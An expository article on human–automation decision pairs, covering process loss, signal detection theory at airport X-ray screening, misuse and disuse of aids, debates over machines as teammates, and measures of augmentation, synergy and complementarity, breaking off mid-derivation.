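# Humans and automated systems as decision teams: expertise, coordination and the conditions for better joint decisions

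## Group decisions, decision aids and the basic terms

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a person a judgment, a warning or a recommendation about a case. The term covers a smoke alarm, software that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, and a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis. A person and a decision aid that together produce one decision form a pair. A pair resembles a very small committee, and its success depends on many of the same things, including how good the members are, whether anyone can tell which of them is better, and what happens when they disagree.

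For more than a century, social psychologists have studied when groups of people do better than individuals. Specialists in human factors, the applied psychology of people working with machines, have studied why pilots, plant operators and others who use automation so often trust it at the wrong moments. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) combined these two lines of research in *A Framework of Automation Use*. They argued that the processes that make human groups fall short (mental shortcuts, misplaced trust and reduced effort) could also explain why people with automated aids fall short. The arithmetic of joint decisions is the same whether or not a machine really qualifies as a team member.

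### Potential performance and process loss

A group's result means little without the right baseline. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, make this point with an invented example in which individuals pull an average weight of 100 kg and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups beat the individuals, but by far less than one would expect from four people. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's baseline is the group's potential, which is what the same people would have produced working separately if someone then combined their contributions in the best way the task allows.

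The idea goes back to the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who set it out in an article in 1966 and a book in 1972:

$$\text{actual productivity} = \text{potential productivity} - \text{process loss}$$

A group's potential depends on what the task demands and on the knowledge, skill and tools its members bring. Process loss is what the group loses through poor interaction, for instance when members pull a rope at different moments or adopt the wrong person's answer. Hackman and Morris added a term for process gains in 1975, because working together sometimes makes people try harder or think better. Coordination can still only produce losses in this model, because potential already assumes that members' contributions are combined in the best possible way. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck admit that this standard may be too high and make groups look worse than they are.

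The way to calculate a group's potential depends on the task. When a group pulls a weight, its potential is the sum of its members' contributions. When climbers are roped together, it is the speed of the slowest member. Most decisions about a case are what Steiner called disjunctive tasks, in which the group must settle on one of the answers its members propose and its potential is the performance of its best member. Groups reach that potential more easily when a correct answer is obvious once somebody has said it, which psychologists call a eureka effect. The answer to a riddle is obvious in this way, but the correct reading of a grey shape on an X-ray usually isn't.

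"The best member" can mean two things when one member is better than the other. Suppose a baggage screener is right about 69% of bags and a decision aid is right about 93%. If the best member is the one with the higher overall accuracy, it is the aid, and the pair's potential is 93%. If the best member is whichever one is right about a particular bag, and the two make their mistakes independently, both are wrong on only 0.31 × 0.07, or about 2%, of bags, so the potential rises to 98%. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck seem to mean the second, since they describe potential as growing with every member added, even when all the members are equally able.

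The higher figure shrinks as error correlation rises, that is, as person and machine go wrong on the same cases more often. If the screener also misjudges every bag that the aid misjudges, the potential falls back to 93%. The pair could gain the extra five points only by knowing, for each bag, which of the two to believe. Suppose the pair actually gets 80% right. It has achieved augmentation (it beats the person alone) without synergy (it does not beat both members), and its process loss is 13 points on the first reading or 18 on the second.

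### Misuse and disuse

Human-factors researchers have terms for the ways people fail to get the full benefit of an aid. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. They defined disuse as neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse, their third term, occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how it will affect people's performance.

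Disuse and misuse can be defined without reference to trust. Dzindolet and colleagues define them by gains and losses. A rational person relies on an aid when doing so brings the better expected result, so disuse is failing to rely on it then, and misuse is relying on it when one would do better alone. Trust is a natural explanation for both. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) explains that operators with too little trust disuse what the automation presents, while operators with too much may fail to step in when it breaks down.

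Under that definition, a single wrong decision is weak evidence of misuse. A screener who follows the 93% aid on a bag it misjudges has made an error but may not have misused the aid, because deciding alone would have been more likely to go wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse by how often people erred when the aid erred, and disuse by how often they erred when the aid was right. These measures are convenient, but a sensible person who always follows a more accurate aid because they cannot spot its mistakes would get the worst possible score for misuse.

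Reliance is the neutral term for how far a person's decision follows the machine's advice. Some authors use "reliance" more narrowly, to mean taking no action when there is no alarm, and call acting on an alarm "compliance".

### Signal detection at the X-ray machine

Airport security is a good example because screeners have only two choices for each bag, to flag it or pass it. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how screeners inspect X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and bombs, at some airports with an aid that highlights areas that might contain explosives. Flagging a dangerous bag is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a harmless bag is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of dangerous bags that screeners flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share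 of harmless bags they flag.

Signal detection theory is a model of how those rates arise. In the standard version, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out, everything the screener sees in an image comes down to one number, the strength of the evidence for a threat. Dangerous bags produce higher numbers on average. But a hair dryer can look sinister and a well-hidden blade can look like nothing much, so the numbers for the two kinds of bag overlap. The model assumes that both follow a bell-shaped normal curve of the same width. Put the average for harmless bags at zero and measure in standard deviations. The average for dangerous bags then lies at a distance d′ ("d prime"), and this distance is the screener's sensitivity. The screener flags every bag whose number exceeds a cut-off c, the decision criterion. It follows that

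$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-c)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Writing z for the inverse of Φ, one can recover sensitivity from the two observed rates:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

A screener who lowers the criterion catches more bombs but also stops more innocent travellers. Raising it does the reverse. Neither change affects d′. The main reason for using the theory is that it separates how well people discriminate from their bias towards one answer. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example from medicine. In 1949 the radiologist Garland pointed out to colleagues that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. The classifications differed partly because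 radiologists used different criteria.

Landy works through an example with counts that could belong to a trainee screener. Out of 60 dangerous bags the trainee flags 47, and out of 60 harmless ones 21. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate 0.35, so d′ is 0.784 + 0.385, or about 1.17. The criterion sits at 0.385. The neutral position would be halfway between the two averages, at d′/2 or 0.58, so this trainee leans towards flagging. (Stanislaw and Todorov measure c from the neutral point instead, so that zero means no leaning. Both conventions are common, and it is worth checking which one an author uses.)

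Converting d′ into plain accuracy takes one more step. If half the bags are dangerous, the proportion of correct decisions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(d' - c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(c)$$

and when the criterion is neutral, at c = d′/2, the two terms are equal and the whole expression reduces to Φ(d′/2). A d′ of zero gives 50%, which is guessing. A d′ of 1 gives about 69%, a d′ of 2 about 84%, and a d′ of 3 about 93%. The screener and the aid in the earlier example are therefore a judge with d′ = 1 and a judge with d′ = 3, a level that McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, calls "fairly high sensitivity" for an aid. The trainee's leaning, incidentally, costs very little: 86 correct decisions out of 120 is 71.7%, against 72.1% with a neutral criterion.

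Real checkpoints are nowhere near half and half, and then the neutral criterion is no longer the best one. Landy derives the criterion with the highest expected gain. With P(N) and P(S) for the proportions of harmless and dangerous bags, and with the cost of each error measured against a correct decision on the same bag, it is

$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{P(N)}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right]$$

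The two terms in the bracket shift a screener's best criterion in opposite directions. If d′ is 2, one bag in 50 is dangerous and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is about 2.9. A screener who adopted it would judge about 98% of all bags correctly but catch only 17% of the dangerous ones. If a miss is instead 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the bracket comes to zero and the best criterion returns to the neutral point, where the hit rate is 84%. Landy adds that people seem poorly equipped to find the best criterion when one kind of case is much rarer than the other.

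An aid's reliability usually means the percentage of its judgments that are correct, but two aids with the same reliability can have different d′ values. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, matches reliabilities of 70%, 80% and 90% to d′ values of 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56, as Φ(d′/2) implies. Huegli and colleagues also describe an aid that is 90% correct, but its hit rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of 9% give a d′ of only about 2.0. In their setting, 4.2% of bags contain explosives, so a device that never sounded an alarm would be correct on 95.8% of bags. Because harmless bags are so common, only about 27% of the aid's alarms are correct.

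That last figure largely explains disuse. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, and they blamed designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and omissions without considering how rare the target event is. People who hear mostly false alarms start to ignore alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

The statistic d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the two curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot test either assumption with simple yes-or-no answers. If the widths differ, a change of criterion alone will shift the computed d′.

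### Expertise, recognition, use and coordination

Member expertise is how accurately a member, human or machine, judges the task when working alone. The screener's expertise can be measured by the 69% accuracy, or better by the d′ of 1, because d′ does not change with leaning or with the share of dangerous bags. Expertise still depends on both the judge and the task. A bomb inside a laptop is harder to see when the laptop is in a packed bag than when it lies in a tray. The packed bag raises task uncertainty, which is how far the available evidence leaves the right answer open. A boundary condition is a feature of the task or the members that changes whether assistance helps or harms.

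Recognition of expertise means correctly identifying the better judge. A screener may recognise that the aid is right more often overall or that it is right about a particular bag, and the second is much harder. Outcome feedback, which means being told the correct answer after each decision, would help with both, but screeners get it only for flagged bags, which are searched, and not for the bags they pass.

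*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats recognition on the single case as a signal detection problem of its own, in which the person tries to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Write p for the person's accuracy alone and a for the aid's. Let H be the chance that a person who was wrong takes correct advice, and F the chance that a person who was right takes incorrect advice. If errors are independent, the pair's accuracy is

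$$p\,a + p(1-a)(1-F) + (1-p)\,a\,H$$

With the screener at 0.69 and the aid at 0.93, the pair is right 69% of the time if the screener never takes the advice (H and F both zero) and 93% if the screener always takes it. Perfect recognition, with H at 1 and F at 0, gives the 98% of the second reading of potential. A screener with some ability to tell good advice from bad, say H = 0.6 and F = 0.3, brings the pair to only 85%, eight points below always taking the advice. Wrongly rejecting advice lowers accuracy far more than wrongly accepting it, because the aid is right and the screener wrong on about 29% of bags, while the reverse is true on about 5%.

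Use of expertise means giving the better judge more weight in the decision. It can fail even when recognition has succeeded. A screener may know that the aid is the better judge and still overrule it, perhaps out of pride or because the screener will have to answer for a missed bomb. Another screener may never have noticed that the aid was better. Both would show a low H, so the formula cannot be used to tell them apart. They would need different remedies, since information might help only the screener who had not noticed.

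Coordination is the arrangement of who judges what, in which order, with what information, and who has the final say. (The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* uses a broader definition from organisational research, "managing dependencies between activities".) Checkpoints coordinate screeners and aids in different ways. Huegli and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the first, the aid highlights an area and the screener decides whether the alarm is genuine. In the second, every bag with an alarm goes straight to a secondary search, whatever the screener thinks. Zhou describes a third, in which the system hides the images it has judged safe and the operator checks only the rest. Under the first arrangement, the screener can correct the aid's misses and false alarms, but can also overrule it when it is right. Under the second, the screener can no longer dismiss a true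 alarm. The third saves the most work, but if the aid misses a knife, no person will look at the image.

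## Whether a machine can count as a team member

The case for applying group research to a person and a decision aid is an argument by analogy, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision team consists of two or more judges who share an aim, have distinct roles and depend on each other.
2. Findings about group decisions concern how people form, weigh and combine judgments.
3. A decision aid supplies judgments that a person must weigh.
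4. So the findings about groups should carry over to the pair.

Premise 1 follows common usage among team researchers. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and come together to pursue a goal. It counts an AI system as a member if the system takes on a role and can function interdependently. Two members are technically enough, although most team research involves three or more. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition from organisational research, which also requires members to interact socially and would therefore exclude a smoke alarm.

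A machine has no aim of its own, but its designers choose how it balances misses against false alarms. If its user would choose the same balance, the two share an aim in the only sense needed for the mathematics of joint decisions.

Premise 3 is true of most aids, but whether it holds depends on how the work is arranged. If every alarm sends a bag straight to a secondary search, the screener has no decision to make about the alarm.

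Most of the difficulty lies in premise 2. Some findings about groups follow from arithmetic. How well two judges could do together depends on their accuracies and the correlation between their errors, whether they are radiologists or algorithms. Other findings depend on what people want and feel. For example, group members defer to a senior colleague, avoid embarrassing one another, or ease off when somebody else will do the work. These findings might still describe the human in a human-machine pair, but researchers have to test them again with a machine as the partner.

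The weak version of this conclusion is that models of team performance are a good standard for judging a human and a machine working together. The strong version is that designers should build machines as team-mates and users should treat them as such. The weak version can be true even if the strong one is false. For example, we can judge a screener and an X-ray algorithm by the standard of a good committee without making the algorithm behave like a colleague.

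### An alarm, a classifier and a chatbot

A smoke alarm has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so the weak claim applies to it. One can calculate how well a household would do if it made ideal use of the alarm and compare that with how well it actually does. The strong claim adds almost nothing here. Lyons and colleagues suggest that people may not need a social context to work with a machine whose actions they can predict precisely, and a good alarm is highly predictable.

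The weak claim best fits a diagnostic classifier, such as one that gives each mammogram a probability of cancer. The classifier and the radiologist judge the same images, so a researcher can measure each of them alone, count how often they go wrong on the same images, and work out how well the pair could perform. Thinking of the classifier as a team-mate might suggest useful features, such as a warning when an image is unlike anything in its training data, but a competent engineer could think of that warning without the metaphor.

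A chatbot that discusses a diagnosis is the most natural candidate for the strong claim, since a doctor can question it, ask for alternatives and argue. But the yardstick is harder to apply here, because the chatbot's answer depends on what the doctor chose to mention and the doctor's opinion shifts during the conversation, so there may be no two separate judgments to compare. A researcher can still test each alone on written cases, but the chatbot's accuracy on those may differ from its accuracy when a tired doctor describes the patient.

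### Cognitive, social and motivational processes

Dzindolet and colleagues made the most explicit early attempt to apply findings about human groups to people working with automated systems. They took three explanations of over-reliance on automation that Mosier and Skitka had proposed in 1996, matched each to a process that makes human groups less productive, and extended them to cover disuse, or relying on automation too little.

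In the cognitive process, people save effort by adopting the automated aid's answer instead of examining the evidence, a shortcut that Mosier and Skitka called automation bias. Although the name refers only to automation, Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to take the same shortcut with advice from a human.

In the social process, an operator compares the aid's apparent reliability with their own. Dzindolet and colleagues call the difference the aid's perceived utility. On this account, improving an aid will not increase reliance until the operator thinks it is more reliable than they are. Operators can misjudge both their own reliability and the aid's, because people tend to overrate themselves and to expect too much of automation they have not yet used.

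The motivational process is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. According to the psychologist Shepperd, effort depends on whether it seems necessary, whether the group's success will bring a reward, and whether the reward is worth the trouble. In a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty, members of nine-person groups thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone did. Group members did not slacken when the object was a detached doorknob, a harder task on which each person's ideas seemed to matter more. An operator who believes an automated aid performs better may likewise feel dispensable. Having other tasks to do also makes the effort more burdensome. Parasuraman and colleagues found over-reliance on automated monitoring only among people who also had two manual tasks to perform.

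Dzindolet and colleagues drew on experiments in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, each for three-quarters of a second. About half contained a soldier, often well camouflaged. In one study, the students saw an aid's answer before giving their own. They erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as more misuse than disuse. However, even sensible reliance on a good aid would produce such a gap. Better evidence of misuse is that students relied no more on an aid that was right 90% of the time than on one that was right 60% of the time.

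In other studies the students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten randomly selected slides, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far superior, 81% chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to automation bias, which could operate only when students saw the aid's answer first. But the studies also differed in what they measured. One measured errors slide by slide, while the others measured a single choice about whose answers would earn the coupons, and some students wrote that it seemed fairer to be paid for their own performance.

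Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish action errors, in which an operator knowingly picks the worse option, from appraisal errors, in which the operator misjudges which option is better. This is very close to the difference between failing to use expertise and failing to recognise it. Many of the 81% presumably made action errors, since they had seen the scores, but some may have made appraisal errors. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of participants justified their disuse of the aid by writing that they trusted it less than themselves.

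The framework supports the weak claim, because ideas about groups yielded predictions that researchers could test on pairs. But its predictions about high stakes are muddled. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that larger rewards and penalties make people work harder and rely less on the aid, so disuse may be the bigger problem in combat. Yet they also predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced the disuse in their own experiments. Loafing is also limited to one member of the pair, the human. As Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015) point out in *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, an automated agent cannot work more or less than its programming dictates.

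### What a team player would have to do

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, set out what it would take for a machine to count as a team member, starting with joint activity among people. In their analysis, this activity depends first on a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together, align goals to some degree and repair misunderstandings. Anyone who wants to drop out has to signal it, as drivers rushing someone to hospital might do by turning on their emergency lights.

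The participants must also be mutually predictable, so that each can plan around the others, and directable, so that each can change what the others are doing as conditions change. Finally, they need common ground, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that make brief messages intelligible. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure he had noticed an event on their shared display. The display did not show the commander who had noticed what.

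The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. A machine should fulfil the compact, model other participants' intentions, be predictable, be directable, make its own status and intentions obvious, interpret people's signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help to manage attention, and limit the effort that coordination takes. Some of these matter even for simple aids. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without showing the crew, until it nears its limits and they have to take over unprepared. Similarly, a classifier that attaches an ordinary-looking score to a badly blurred scan gives the radiologist no sign that the scan was hard to classify. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues expect such alarms to go off too early or too late because they don't take account of context.

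Other requirements, like negotiating goals, make sense only for machines closer to conversational agents. The requirements can also conflict, since a machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict. In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They imagined future agents might take part in a limited way, as a young child or a novice does.

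### Goals and responsibility

People are quite willing to treat a computer as a teammate. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, told some of their 56 participants that they and a computer depended on each other, and those participants came to see themselves and the computer as a team. Yet Nass later wrote with Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates". They reasoned that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it cannot.

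Groom, in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, lists what team research demands of a member: a common goal, shared mental models (similar internal pictures of the task and the team), a willingness to put the group's needs first, a positive view of interdependence, knowledge of one's role, and trust. Robots have only a few simple goals, set by a human. A robot might roll into a burning building and destroy itself, and its human partners might feel betrayed. Groom considered conversation the most basic requirement, because without it people could not be sure that the robot shared their goal. No robot came close to meeting that requirement in 2008, but chatbots have changed that. Groom also allowed that a robot might get by with a substitute for mental models if it served a similar purpose, so part of the objection to robots as team members was about what machines could do at the time.

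Better software does not make a machine responsible. Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, argues that computers are not responsible participants, legally or morally, and predicts that this will remain so. Shneiderman also thinks the teammate metaphor leads to poor designs. One team built a rescue robot that sent its operator written descriptions of what its camera picked up, when a photograph would have conveyed more information faster. Shneiderman prefers "supertools" that make full use of what computers do unusually well, and considers it a fallacy to infer that machines should be social because people respond to them socially.

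The National Academies' committee replies that "teammate" does not imply humanness. It points out that people form good teams with animals, and that who controls whom is a separate question from who is on the team. It also agrees that human-like features are misleading. The reply is a fair answer to the charge that only responsible agents can be members, since a search dog can belong to a team without being held liable. It is less effective against Shneiderman's worry about design, because "teammate" will suggest a human colleague to many engineers however the committee defines it. An article in *Communications of the ACM* prefers "co-pilot", because the pilot directs the co-pilot, makes the critical decisions and has ultimate responsibility.

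Lyons and colleagues argue for the strong claim. A pilot who trusts an autopilot without thinking about it would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a human wingman. They argue that such close cooperation draws on social habits that humans evolved for foraging and fighting in groups, and that a machine can benefit from those habits if people treat it as a partner. They cite an experiment in which people complied with a route planner twice as often when they could see its reasons for redirecting a drone. Showing reasons is useful, but a tool can do that too, and more compliance improves decisions only if the planner is right often enough.

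The label may also affect how people handle disagreement. In *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues propose that people who see a robot as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as technical and compromise if they trust its performance, while people who see it as a human-like team-mate with its own mind will take the disagreement more personally. If they are right, designing a machine to seem like a team-mate could bring back some of the social friction that working with a machine might otherwise avoid.

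None of this counts against the weak claim, because the formulas for a pair's accuracy contain no term for goals or liability. Responsibility can still affect the pair's accuracy, but only by changing how the person weighs the advice.

### Trust in people and trust in machines

A more serious objection to borrowing results from group research is that people may respond differently to the same advice when it comes from a machine rather than a person. *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007) is a review devoted to this question.

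People can expect different things of a machine and a person before either gives advice. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that either the automated aid or the previous participant would advise them on the 200 slides, and that this adviser was not perfect. The students expected about 14 errors from the machine and 46 from the person. Researchers call the belief that automation is nearly flawless the perfect automation schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024) note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent studies contradict the earlier evidence for it.

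If people do expect machines to be nearly perfect, they should lose more trust in a machine than in a colleague after an obvious mistake. Some researchers think that people are more sensitive to machines' errors. But people's behaviour does not always match their trust. Lee and Moray studied operators running a simulated orange juice plant in which one subsystem failed periodically. The operators rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure.

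Trust also depends on circumstances. Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Trust in the tool fell as workload rose, and trust in the human rose with perceived risk. The effect of workload seems to conflict with the prediction by Dzindolet and colleagues that busy people rely more on automation, although people can rely on a tool they do not much trust if they lack time for an alternative.

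People also reject human and machine advice for different reasons. In one of the coupon experiments, 44% of students with a human aid justified relying on themselves by saying they were morally obliged to, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid.

These differences limit which findings about human teams can be applied to teams with machines. The formula for a pair's accuracy is the same for any adviser, but the rates at which people take good and bad advice (H and F in the formula) may differ between advisers, even equally accurate ones, so researchers have to measure these rates separately for machines.

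### Simplified pictures of teamwork

Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014) argue in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* that designers who copy human teamwork usually copy a simplified version of it. They derived seven principles of effective human teams from the literature, including studies of nuclear power plant crews. These include belief in the team, good leadership, mutual monitoring, and awareness that each member has a different mental model of the situation. Most of the principles apply poorly to machines, whose performance doesn't depend on team spirit or on how well they are led.

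Joe and colleagues also describe a computerised system for emergency procedures in a nuclear control room. It retrieved data and kept track of the current step, which reduced the work so much that one person could manage the procedure alone. The other operators felt out of the loop and were unsure what to do. The system performed its tasks but damaged the human team, which neither the designers nor the plant staff had foreseen.

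The National Academies' committee reports a similar result from a team of three that controlled a remotely piloted aircraft, with software in one of the roles. The software could communicate in restricted natural language but did not provide information its human partners needed until they asked, which caused delays. The humans then began to behave the same way, and coordination broke down across the team. In the same line of research, however, software that demonstrated good coordination could subtly coach the people it worked with.

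Joe and colleagues say that their conclusion "is not a showstopper". In their view, designers can have a machine imitate a team-mate's useful behaviour where possible, and should otherwise find another way to achieve the same end. This is sensible advice, but it amounts to giving up the strong claim as a general rule and deciding feature by feature. The committee lists as an open question whether models of human or human-animal teams suit human-AI teams at all.

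### Teaming without a human-like partner

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, keep the language of teams but use "teaming" to mean a process of collaboration. They state that viewing AI as a prospective team-mate does not imply human-like agency. They find the word useful because using it requires people to settle who has authority and who is responsible, and they hold that an AI system cannot bear responsibility.

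Gonzalez and colleagues place AI systems on a spectrum from static tools, whose recommendations people accept or ignore, to partners that adjust their suggestions to what people do. A more capable system does not automatically get more authority. In safety-critical decisions, they want AI to remain an adviser that organises information and points out inconsistencies. In other decisions, it may raise alerts or prompt people to reconsider. Humans set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions.

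This usage avoids most of Shneiderman's concerns about responsibility, but it does not remove the conflict that Klein and colleagues noticed between adapting to people and being predictable to them. For example, if a screener's aid keeps adjusting its suggestions, the screener has to keep relearning when to trust them.

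## Three standards for judging a pair's performance

If a pair is a very small committee, there are at least three standards by which to judge it, and they often disagree about the same result. Write L for average loss, which is what a judge's errors cost per case. In the simplest version every error costs 1 and L is the error rate. A pair achieves augmentation if

$$L_{\text{pair}} < L_{\text{person}}$$

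and synergy if

$$L_{\text{pair}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{machine}})$$

Both definitions follow *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which found augmentation but not synergy on average across experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) later found the same.

The third standard is the statistical ideal, the best result obtainable from both members' information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define it as the lowest expected loss that any decision rule could achieve:

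$$L^{*} = \min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(Y, \delta(h, m)\big)\right]$$

Here Y is the truth about the case, h and m are the information the person and the machine have about it, δ is a rule that turns h and m into a decision, and ℓ is the loss from that decision given the truth. Copying the person and copying the machine are both possible rules, so L* is never higher than either member's own loss. A pair meets the standard if its loss equals L*, and it could do better only with information that h and m leave out.

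In the earlier example, the screener and the aid had accuracies of 69% and 93% and made independent errors. Together they got 80% right, which is augmentation without synergy. How far they fell short of the ideal depends on what information they share. If each gives only a verdict, flag or pass, the aid is more likely to be right whenever they disagree, so the ideal is always to follow the aid, and synergy is impossible. If each also reports how strong the evidence looks, the best combination is right about 94.3% of the time, against 93.3% for the aid alone. A pair that got 93.8% right would then have synergy but still fall short of the ideal.

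The ideal is well below the 98% that someone would score by always knowing which of the two to believe. Researchers often report this perfect-chooser score, and it is easy to mistake for an achievable one. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI system had behaved safely or honestly. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% and an AI model on 65.3%. A perfect chooser between the two would have scored 78.0%. But when Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules for choosing, in 260 configurations, even the best rule for each configuration averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. The gap of nearly 13 points between the model and a perfect chooser mainly measures how differently people and the model err. A better rule might close some of that gap, but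 nobody knows how much of it can be closed.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the second and third standards as the ends of a scale. The bottom is the score from always following whichever member is better overall. The top is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and follows one of the recommendations. Amin and colleagues' ideal is slightly broader because it also allows answers that neither member gave. The difference between the top and bottom scores is the most that collaboration can add.

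In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was so much better than the people that the two ends of the scale almost coincided. Guo and colleagues concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying synergy. They also reanalysed data on law-school admission questions from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020), where the two members were about equally accurate. There the pairs did better than either member alone in every condition, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the machine somewhat too often, which lowered their performance a little, but following it on the wrong questions lowered it far more.

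The top of the scale is hard to measure because every review or exam question is different, so nobody can observe how often the machine is right on any particular one. Guo and colleagues calculated one estimate that is too high, because it treats the outcomes as known, and one that is too low, because it groups similar cases together. Their conclusions held under both estimates.

### Complementary team performance

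Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call synergy "complementary team performance" and score it 1 if a pair achieves it and 0 if not. They add two graded measures. The complementarity potential is the better member's entire loss, because a flawless pair would remove all of it. The complementarity effect is the part of that loss the pair removes.

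They illustrate this with 25 invented cases. The machine alone gets 13 wrong, the person alone gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. The potential is the machine's 13 errors. Eight of these are "inherent", because the person alone had the right answer, and five are "collaborative", because the two could reach the right answer only by working it out together. Suppose the pair corrects 3 of the inherent errors and 3 of the collaborative ones, but gets 2 cases wrong that the machine alone would have got right. The pair then makes 9 errors, so the effect is 4, or 31% of the potential.

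Hemmer and colleagues subtract those two spoiled cases from the collaborative part, which makes the inherent part look better than it should. In one of their experiments, 144 people classified 15 distorted photographs with one of two machines. Hemmer and colleagues had trained one machine to do well on images that people find hard, and had picked the photographs so that both machines were wrong on 26.7% of them. People alone were wrong on about 30%. The pairs were wrong on 24.7% with the ordinary machine and 14.6% with the specially trained one, which shows how much error correlation matters. Hemmer and colleagues report that the second group realised 89% of its inherent potential, a gain of 22 points of accuracy. That 89% leaves out the loss of about 10 points by the same people, nearly all of it from overruling the machine when it was right.

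A yes-or-no measure also does not distinguish a tiny gain from a large one. In their other experiment, people estimated house prices with a machine whose average error was $163,080. Pairs working from the same data as the machine had an average error of $160,095. That counts as complementary team performance, but chance could easily have produced the difference. When people could also see a photograph of the house, which the machine did not have, the pairs' average error fell to $148,009, a statistically significant improvement on the machine.

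### Eight patterns of right and wrong

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out what has to happen in individual cases for synergy to appear. They use seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision. Each of the three answers is right (1) or wrong (0), which makes eight possible patterns. The table gives the counts for two of the seven datasets.

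| Pattern | Person alone | Machine alone | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
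| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

The pair's accuracy is the share of cases whose pattern ends in 1. The machine's accuracy is the share with a 1 in the middle. Subtract the second from the first, and the patterns that appear in both (011 and 111) cancel:

$$\text{pair} - \text{machine} = [P(101) - P(010)] + [P(001) - P(110)]$$

The same subtraction for the person gives

$$\text{pair} - \text{person} = [P(011) - P(100)] + [P(001) - P(110)]$$

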